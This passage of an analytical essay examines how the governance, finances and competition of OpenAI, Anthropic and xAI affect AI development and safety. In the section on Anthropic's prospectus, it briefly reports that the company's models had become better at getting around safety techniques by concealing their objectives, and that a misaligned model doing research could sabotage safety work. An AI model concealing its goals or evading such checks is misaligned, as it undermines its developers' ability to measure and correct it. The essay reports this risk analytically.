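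Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and much more later, but it got no seat on the board. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive. They also had the power to decide when OpenAI had built AGI, which gave them some leverage over Microsoft, whose licence to OpenAI's technology didn't cover AGI.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

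The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated Sam Altman's firing for OpenAI's new board, concluded that trust had broken down and that the directors hadn't acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. That doesn't fit the common account of safety losing to money. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, linked the loss of trust to safety. She said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Both accounts may be biased, since WilmerHale was working for the people who replaced Toner and she was defending her own decision.

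Even if WilmerHale is right about the motive, the directors could do little with their legal powers once the staff and the largest investor opposed them. Any later board that wanted to halt a training run against Altman's wishes would have to expect the same revolt.

### The plan that OpenAI gave up

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into an independently run public benefit corporation. It said investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares and a simpler structure. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit would have become an entirely separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

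The nonprofit would have received shares in exchange, but critics thought it was also giving up control, which is harder to price. Buyers normally pay extra for control of a company. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen put that premium at at least $30 billion, according to The Markup (2025), and doubted that the nonprofit's board was independent enough to insist on it.

Investors had also given OpenAI a deadline to restructure. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, it kept the right to cut the sum to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't done so by the end of the year.

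In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though the new plan still replaced capped returns with ordinary shares. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) still told Bonta that the petition rested on serious misconceptions.

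### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's recapitalization had to satisfy both Delaware, where the company is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a formal statement that she did not object (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed an agreement with OpenAI under which the nonprofit keeps control of the new corporation (California Attorney General, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025).

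| Power | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing who runs the business | The nonprofit's board | Shareholders | The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | Shares | About 26% of the shares |
| Stopping a release | The nonprofit's board and, from 2024, its safety committee | No explicit role for the nonprofit | The nonprofit's safety committee |
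| Outside supervision | The states' general powers over charities | The states' general powers over the separate charity | Written commitments, regular meetings and advance notice of major changes |

According to State AG Report's summary of the Delaware terms, the company must also put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests, and the nonprofit keeps its access to OpenAI's research. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reported that Microsoft received a 27 per cent stake, slightly more than the nonprofit's, and that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, pledged $25 billion for health and AI safety.

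The foundation's financial stake will shrink whenever OpenAI sells new stock. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Paypers. If the foundation bought none of those shares, that round alone would have reduced its stake from 26 per cent to about 22 per cent. Its right to choose the directors doesn't depend on how many shares it owns.

Critics worry less about these rules than about the people who apply them. When OpenAI restructured, the foundation and the company had almost identical boards. OpenAI promised only that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors would not also sit on the company's board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Weissman told the newspaper that the foundation's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. His claim overlooks the board's dismissal of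 Altman, although Altman's reinstatement gives it some support. Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* also thought the company could end up directing the charity that is supposed to control it.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman of enriching themselves from a charity. By the trial, he was seeking up to $134 billion. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and decided unanimously that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). She said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported.

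The jury answered only the questions about timing, so nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the charity. Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

OpenAI's defence was the most useful evidence from the trial for the racing diagnosis. Its lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). This argument gives competition as the reason for loosening the charity's hold on the money, and it matches what OpenAI told the public in 2024, though lawyers choose arguments to win cases. Even admirers of the settlement cited competition. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, praised it for keeping the nonprofit in charge and giving the company the flexibility to compete, in *Senator Coons statement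 on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025).

### OpenAI waits to list

The verdict removed one obstacle to selling OpenAI's shares to the public. The company soon announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers, but said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

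In September, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, saying it would be an ill-advised moment "given everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying it existed so that the company could make decisions that weren't obviously in its shareholders' interest.

The delay could be an example of a lab giving up money for safety, but safety may only have strengthened a decision that OpenAI was already making for financial reasons. OpenAI had been leaning towards a delay since June, before the Hugging Face incident. Three people involved in the discussions had told The New York Times that Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation and that advisers thought the markets were too volatile, according to The Decoder.

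Brockman said in early November that OpenAI expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). On 18 November, Altman repeated that the company would go public eventually but gave no date (Eastmoney, *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓*, 2026). Anthropic's shares started trading the next day.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic was never a nonprofit. It tried to get some of the same protection from a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who own no shares and can choose some of the company's directors. In the original design, which Anthropic described on its website, five trustees would gradually gain the right to choose a majority of the board.

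By the time it filed to go public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic had added several kinds of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies must file before first selling stock to the public, describes them as follows:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Any claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
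| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Outside investors therefore can't outvote the founders in a general vote, even if they all vote together. The founders' share also decides who fills the board seats that the trust doesn't control. The trust's directors can outvote the founders' choices on the board and could in principle replace Dario Amodei.

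But the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over afterwards. In 2023, the check on the trustees was a supermajority of stockholders, and the required supermajority was meant to grow over time, as the trust's designers explained in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). So power over the trust seems to have moved from investors towards insiders in the years when Anthropic took in most of its capital.

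This arrangement comes close to giving Anthropic's founders and staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff exercised in 2023 by threatening to resign. If directors chosen by the trustees tried to stop a profitable model, founders and staff who disagreed could win under the company's own rules. Whether that makes Anthropic safer depends on which group is more cautious. Many employees are deeply worried about AI, but they also own stock.

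Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined it in 2026, and Anthropic praised his understanding of how economies react to disruption. An economist can be a good judge of whether managers are being honest with the board, but may find it harder to tell whether a model's safety tests are adequate.

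Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and was worth $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The first trade, at $111.50 against an offer price of $83, briefly took its value above $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

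### What Anthropic told investors

A company can face lawsuits if it misleads the people who buy its shares, so a prospectus is better evidence than a speech of what managers know. A prospectus also tends to list every danger the lawyers can think of. Anthropic's warnings fill about 94 of 300 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said that Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce faults into its successors. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their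 alignment "may decline as a result".

Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, which it calls "closing the loop", and it expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does.

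Together, these statements come closer to the definition of reckless racing than anything in the labs' published safety policies. Anthropic knows that handing AI research to AI may weaken its ability to detect misaligned models, but it intends to continue because competitors would otherwise win. The filing doesn't show whether Anthropic's precautions are adequate or whether the benefits justify the risk.

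In October Amodei replied at length to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed ways in which Anthropic behaves like any other racing company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. Amodei named choices that had cost Anthropic a lot of money, including very strict filters against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its clash with the American military over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company had also contributed 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly, but he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

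Calvin's list included an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that one better, but he stands by the "race to the top" strategy behind it.

### xAI drops the label

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, a form similar to Anthropic's. xAI had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported from state records more than a year later. Musk had already sued OpenAI by that May, accusing it of abandoning its mission. xAI merged with his social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX listed its shares that June, so investing in Grok now means buying shares in SpaceX.

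Dropping its benefit status probably doesn't explain why xAI released Grok 4's safety report late, since the company later published fuller reports without restoring that status. The status had probably never restrained xAI much, because only shareholders can normally sue a benefit corporation's directors for neglecting the public, and xAI's dominant shareholder was Musk. Anthropic's benefit status has the same weakness, and Anthropic has no agreement with an attorney general like the ones OpenAI signed.

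### Did investors gain the power to prevent a slowdown?

Investors gained less formal power than the phrase "for-profit conversion" suggests. OpenAI's shareholders still can't appoint its board, and Anthropic's can't outvote its founders. But in October 2025, Microsoft extended its rights to OpenAI's models to 2032, even if AGI arrives first, and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel must confirm any claim by its board to have built AGI. The charity can therefore no longer cut off Microsoft, its largest corporate partner, by declaring AGI.

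Nobody has produced a case in which investors blocked a decision to slow down. The closest is the reversal of Altman's dismissal, but according to WilmerHale, the dismissal wasn't about speed. OpenAI's most criticised conduct came before the restructuring. The nonprofit was fully in charge, and investors' profits were still capped, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, rushed the tests of GPT-4o and left the Superalignment team short of chips. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026, after removing the profit caps. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay soon after going public, when new shareholders were presumably paying close attention.

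Those who think labs are racing recklessly can answer that investors rarely need to give orders. OpenAI already depended on Microsoft's money when it released ChatGPT, so the nonprofit's control was under strain long before the legal restructuring. SoftBank didn't have a vote in 2025 either, but OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion if it didn't finish restructuring on time. Managers who know they will need to raise money again next year can work out what a long pause would cost. This argument is plausible, but it implies that the pressure comes from needing so much capital, which a charity training frontier models would also need.

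Competition has helped change OpenAI's structure, but the new structure has so far had a smaller effect on how the company competes. A fairer test of the new structure would be a launch that OpenAI's managers wanted and its safety committee wanted to stop.

### Was the charity the fetter?

OpenAI's history counts against the view that capitalism holds AI back, because it suggests that nonprofit ownership limited the lab and private ownership removed that limit. The nonprofit structure restricted how much capital OpenAI could raise, and the lab then loosened it in favour of private investors. After that, OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round, three times the SoftBank deal. Its next generation of models also came sooner than the last, though AI's growing help with research could explain much of that.

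The details weaken the point a little. OpenAI had already attracted tens of billions of dollars while the profit caps were in place, although much of the later money was conditional on their removal. The nonprofit still appoints the board, so ending the caps, rather than ending nonprofit control, released the capital. Anthropic's fundraising supports this interpretation. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion before it listed, while telling investors that outsiders with no financial stake would choose most of its directors. Investors seem willing to accept very unusual governance as long as nobody limits their profits.

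A Marxist needn't dispute any of this. In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx described how joint-stock companies made possible enterprises far too large for any individual capitalist, and he regarded them as a step, taken within capitalism, towards social ownership. He would hardly have been surprised that a charity funded by donations gave way to a company that could sell shares. Marxists care who controls that company, and by that measure the change from nonprofit to for-profit looks smaller than either side usually claims. As in 2019, a handful of directors whom the public didn't elect control OpenAI. At Anthropic, seven founders hold half the votes. Neither company's workers can decide what it builds, though Anthropic's can vote on a few matters.

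Ownership of the gains did change. Under the old profit caps, if AI had become unprecedentedly valuable, nearly all of the excess would have gone to a charity with a duty to benefit humanity. Now about three-quarters or more of it would go to Microsoft, other investors and staff. That is a serious objection on grounds of fairness, but it supports the claim that capitalism is holding AI back only if the new owners put AI to worse use than the charity would have. The charity's record gives little reason to assume that. When it had full control, it kept ChatGPT's weights private and was selling subscriptions within three months of launch.

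## Does spending hundreds of billions show capital driving AI or holding it back?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so much of the spending on AI appears in other companies' accounts. The table shows capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) at four of the largest American builders of data centres. The figures for past years come from the companies' financial reports. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiled the forecasts for 2026 after the October results.

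| Billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 131 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total (rounded) | 155 | 154 | 250 | 412 | 720–740 |

Most of this money now goes on data centres, chips and power supply, but Amazon's figures also include warehouses, and Microsoft's include equipment on long leases. Total spending didn't rise in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, partly because Amazon was building fewer warehouses. It then grew by more than two and a half times in two years. In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent over $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to other firms delivering capacity late, not to Microsoft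 wanting to spend less.

Announcements are a much worse guide to spending than published accounts. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX launched Stargate, a venture that was supposed to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, including $100 billion immediately. By September 2025 OpenAI counted more than $400 billion of investment over three years, but this was the expected cost of planned sites. Stargate is private and publishes no accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much its partners have spent.

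### What the labs earn and owe

OpenAI doesn't publish quarterly results either. When it raised money in March 2026, it put its revenue at about $2 billion a month, or $6 billion a quarter. Microsoft's accounts suggest that OpenAI lost roughly $12 billion in the third quarter of 2025. In November 2025, Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but the change suggests that some of the $1.4 trillion was negotiable.

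Anthropic's accounts are fuller because it was about to sell shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second quarter and about twelve times as much as a year before. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the previous quarter. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting entry, made because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable.

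Anthropic blamed its $567 million third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power it bought at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also took a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Press reports give very different totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend. Its first filing, on 26 October, listed contracts but left the overall total blank, so readers calculated their own. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted at least $542 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reached as much as $750 billion by including chip leases. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

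On 2 November Anthropic gave the missing figure as $895.4 billion, which includes leases that hadn't started and deals it had signed after September. New commitments explain part of the gap of about $95 billion between this and the $800 billion figure. Within that week, for example, the stated commitment to Google rose by about $7 billion, from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. The rest of the gap is probably a mixture of other new deals and contracts that outsiders had missed or couldn't price. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

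Even the official total of $895.4 billion could change. About $213.8 billion of it is in deals that can be terminated or still depend on certain conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Without those deals, the total is about $682 billion. But Anthropic also expects to pay $150–175 billion under contracts that set no fixed amount, which would bring the total above $1 trillion if all the deals went ahead.

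### Thirteen years of revenue

Anthropic's revenue is $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year. It has promised to spend $895 billion, which is about 13 years of revenue at the current rate.

That sounds hopeless, but revenue is changing too fast for the ratio to mean much. A year earlier, Anthropic was earning at a rate of only $5.5 billion a year, and the same commitments would have equalled 162 years of revenue. The ratio also ignores when the payments fall due:

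| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months from 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| From then to the end of 2030 | $378 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $448 billion | $30 billion |

Half the money isn't due until after 2030, when the yearly payments would be less than half of Anthropic's current annual revenue. The difficult period comes sooner, when Anthropic would be spending $116 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in slightly more than two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. To maintain that ratio, it would need annual revenue of about $232 billion, 3.4 times the present rate. It would reach that level in less than a year if revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, but would need more than three years at 10 per cent a quarter.

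Anthropic told investors that it expects growth to slow. Most of its customers can also cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services, according to Kahn, so Anthropic is relying on customers who haven't made a comparable commitment.

### Can fixed bills make a lab hurry?

Chips lose value quickly because better ones keep coming out. If $10 billion worth of chips stays useful for five years, its owner loses about $2 billion a year, or $230 million in a six-week pause, whether or not the chips run. A lab that rents chips would also lose money in a pause. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion even if it doesn't use the capacity, although payment is due only as they deliver that capacity. Anthropic's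 bills for the next 12 months average about $190 million a day, so if it used none of its computing power for six weeks, it would still owe about $8 billion for that time.

Debt adds to the pressure. Broadcom, a chip company, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for chips. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. The rate is 13 per cent if Anthropic is in breach. At 9 per cent, $10 billion left unpaid for five years would grow to about $15.6 billion. Google can also make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to contracts that Anthropic published with its filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay what it owes.

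A lab that rents computing power for short periods could stop more easily. Anthropic's third-quarter results show how expensive short-term rentals are, and the company now wants to replace them with long contracts. This makes commercial sense, but it would also make a long pause more expensive.

However, a lab that pauses a training run needn't leave its chips idle. Cloud companies have sold capacity as far ahead as 2028, according to 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), a Chinese report on the October results. Computing power is so scarce that a lab can use the spare chips to serve paying customers, or rent fewer chips at short notice. Delaying the release of a finished model can lose sales, because new models bring in customers, and Anthropic attributes much of its growth to them. Fixed bills should therefore give labs a stronger reason to avoid delaying launches than to avoid pausing training.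 Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining probably cost it less than a six-week delay in selling its next model would have.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it owed over the next year. It has since raised billions more by selling shares. In 2023 it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and it seems to have done enough to afford a pause of several months. Amodei said in December 2025 that a lab that buys too little computing power loses customers to competitors, while one that buys too much may be unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts so that it can pay its bills even if sales disappoint.

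Comparing labs also gives some reason to doubt that they rush mainly because of debt. Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue, so they should be under less pressure to rush than Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet fear of losing customers to a rival was apparently enough to make Google launch Bard after two reviewers recommended blocking it, and release Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety report.

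None of these sums links a debt to a particular safety decision. To show a link, a critic would need something like board minutes in which managers cited a payment date when they shortened a test, or a loan contract that released money only after a launch. Evidence that a lab repeatedly cut its testing in the weeks before a revenue target would also help. Google's agreement with Anthropic would be a good place to look, but the published version leaves out the targets.

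Anthropic may soon face a decision of this kind. In its November filing, it said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI progress that has accelerated dramatically because of AI. Meeting that definition could bring stricter safety rules into force. If Anthropic weakened those rules just as its computing bills rose, that would be much stronger evidence against it than the current size of its spending commitments.

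### Did competing labs waste the money?

The spending is very hard to reconcile with the simple claim that capitalism slows AI's development. Private companies have put more and more money into a technology whose training costs few other institutions could meet. According to Timcke, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, a 2026 article in the journal *tripleC*, training GPT-3 cost about $5 million in 2020, while estimates for GPT-4 run to about $100 million. Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024. A critic would have to show that another owner would have spent more, which is implausible, or would have got more for the money.

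Competing labs duplicate some work. Each trains its own models on much the same public text and keeps the weights and many of its methods secret. Suppose five labs each spend $1 billion testing a new training method that has a one in five chance of working. If they all test the same method, they spend $5 billion to learn what one lab could have learned for $1 billion. If they test five different methods with independent chances of success, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

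So it matters how different the labs' experiments are. The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, which suggests that many of their methods are similar. But competition has also tested ideas that one large organisation might have rejected. Google had a chatbot in 2020 but did not release it, and OpenAI later showed how many people wanted one. DeepSeek came close to the leaders with weaker chips and made investors reconsider how much computing power AI needs. A public laboratory could fund several rival teams, but its directors would have to keep funding the ones they thought were wrong.

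Companies can also share equipment if the payment is high enough. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion worth of computing power through 2029 from SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Forlini. Musk is therefore renting chips to a competitor of his own lab. This reduces waste, since the chips go to a company with more customers than it can easily serve. It also suggests that Musk minds a rival's success much less than a high-enmity team in Armstrong and colleagues' model would, or at least that the rent matters more to him.

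Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could keep scarce computing capacity for their own AI or learn about its plans from its orders. If one of them kept chips for its own AI and used them less productively than Anthropic would have, private ownership would be limiting AI in a way that a common owner could avoid.

### Research or customers?

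Labs also have to divide their chips between serving people and building the next model. Kahn gives Anthropic's costs for the first half of 2026 as $2.4 billion for computing that served customers and $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives a lower total of 55 per cent of revenue, or about $9 billion, so Kahn's research figure may include other costs. With either total, research took about three-quarters of the money or slightly more. In Gan's model, racing labs use only half their computing power for research.

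OpenAI turned away new subscribers to its $200 plan in September while it was training new models. Someone who thinks capitalism holds AI back could cite this as evidence that labs are neglecting today's users to beat each other to the next model. But a better model is worth some waiting, and a public laboratory would also have to choose between serving current users and training the next model. Whether the wait holds AI back on balance depends on how long it lasts and how much better the next model is.

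The complaint is more convincing if labs devote so much to research only because their rivals do. In that case, they could all move some chips to customers or safety work without any of them falling behind. Anthropic's accounts don't show whether rivalry is the reason, because a company with no close rivals might also invest heavily in a product that was improving this fast.

Critics also complain that companies steer the technology towards people who can pay. Roughly 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, often for help with programming or accounting. Timcke points out that English makes up 60 to 70 per cent of training data and that Western companies struggle to make good products for African users. A nurse who speaks Amharic may need a good model as much as an American programmer does, but she can't pay nearly as much.

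This is a plausible example of use fettering, but a public laboratory would start with the same problem because the web contains much more English than Amharic. Timcke also thinks that African developers could adapt open models to local needs for much less than it costs to train a frontier model. If so, people whom the big labs serve badly might still get useful AI.

### What if the boom ends in a crash?

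Marxist theories of crisis object instead that capital invests too much in AI rather than too little. Timcke argues that the boom is a case of overaccumulation, meaning that capital has built up beyond what it can profitably use. On this account, investors turned to AI because other industries offered poor returns. Labs must spend billions before they earn anything, and then competition and free open models push down the price of what they sell. Share prices become what Marx called fictitious capital, claims on profits that nobody has made yet. Timcke expects the industry to end up with more computing power and more models than it can sell at a profit, followed by bankruptcies, mergers or a wider financial crisis.

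Later events have weakened some of Timcke's evidence. He cites Anthropic's $61 billion valuation on $5 billion of revenue as a sign of speculation, but by late 2026 its revenue exceeded $61 billion a year, and it had made an operating profit in the second quarter. Computing power is scarce rather than idle. He also cites the disappointing reception of GPT-5 as a sign of limits to progress, but much better models followed. He is right that competition reduces prices, though so far only modestly. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million.

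The prediction could still come true. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public, about 22 times its yearly revenue. The multiple in Timcke's example was 12, so investors are now counting on even more future profit. A glut could also follow the shortages, because companies order data centres while capacity is scarce, and the centres all open a few years later, when demand may have changed.

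A crash could also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Janata Weekly cites an estimate by S&P Global economists that data centres and related technology accounted for 80 per cent of the growth in American private domestic demand in the first half of 2025. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to the risks in the financial system, Reuters reported. The largest cloud companies were on track to sell more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Google, Amazon and Microsoft, for example, have all invested in Anthropic and all sell it computing power. If Anthropic couldn't pay, they would lose on both their shares and their contracts.

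The Bank has no sympathy for Marxism, yet its warning supports part of Timcke's argument. But the Bank only described a risk. It didn't predict a collapse or say that AI can't earn enough to justify the investment. Financial supervisors could limit the borrowing without changing who owns the labs.

A crash could hold AI back by stopping useful research and construction for years. It might also leave cheap equipment for others to use, as the dot-com crash left fibre-optic cables. Chips would be less useful than the cables were, because they go out of date much faster. People worried about safety might welcome the slowdown, although a lab close to bankruptcy would be unlikely to act cautiously.

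### Is it capital that can't stop?

The political theorist Jodi Dean agrees that capital drives the boom but doesn't want to free AI from it. She thinks AI is capital, which she describes as "an acephalous process of accumulation", meaning that nobody is in charge. Dean argues in *AI is Capital* (2026) that people build AI to strengthen capital. Her view is closer to the racing diagnosis than to the claim that capitalism holds technology back. If capital has to grow whatever the consequences, labs will keep building even when their leaders are afraid.

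Dean's essay is short and provisional, and it doesn't explain why labs sometimes pause. Anthropic chose to delay a training run even though $900 billion of commitments were outstanding. Her theory is better at explaining why such pauses are short.

Dean also regards opposition to data centres as class struggle. Fewer data centres make computing power scarcer and more expensive, so some employers will find human workers cheaper than AI. She cites the journalist Karen Hao, who said that resistance stalled more than $100 billion worth of projects in 2025. In November 2026 American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

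This resistance may slow AI, but capital isn't the cause. The companies had the money and wanted to build, but their neighbours refused, much as American chip export controls limit Chinese labs. A public laboratory would need just as much land, water and electricity, and the same voters' approval. Those voters might be more likely to agree if it paid for its own power lines or gave local people a share of the benefits. Private companies could offer that too, but would have to accept lower profits.

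## Why do labs withhold models or restrict who may use them?

After spending billions on a model, a lab would normally want to sell it to as many people as possible. When it refuses, a Marxist can accuse it of use fettering. But labs have several reasons for restricting models and often give more than one at a time. Looking at what makes a lab lift a restriction helps to tell these reasons apart.

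| Reason | Access should widen when | Evidence against this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Safeguards improve, or the danger turns out to be small | The lab restricts harmless models just as tightly |
| Government order | Officials withdraw the order | The restriction outlasts the order |
| Scarce computing power | The lab gets more chips or raises its price | The lab turns away people who would pay, or keeps secrets that need no chips |
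| Protecting profit | Secrecy stops being worth money | The lab loses sales by keeping the restriction |

The case that capitalism is holding AI back is strongest when a lab restricts a model to protect its profits. A chip shortage supports it only if another owner would have more chips or share them out better. Real danger doesn't support it, because any owner would then have a reason to hold back.

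### GPT-2 and GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text fairly convincingly, but released only a version about a twelfth of the full size because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had trained and released their own copy.

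Profit is a poor explanation for OpenAI's initial decision to withhold GPT-2, because OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit and had no product to protect. It later widened access because the danger seemed smaller than it had feared, and because withholding a model that others had copied would have achieved little.

OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 from March 2023 but left the model's size, architecture, training data and methods out of its technical report, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the time being, though he expected safety to matter more later.

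OpenAI's later conduct also points to competition as a motive. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* lists the same details as undisclosed for all three GPT-5.6 models of June 2026, including Luna, the cheapest and weakest. If OpenAI were mainly worried about danger, it would probably say more about Luna than about Sol, its flagship. Safety could still be part of the reason, since methods that work for a small model may also help someone build a large one. But this secrecy makes rivals' work harder without reducing OpenAI's sales.

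### Who could use Mythos?

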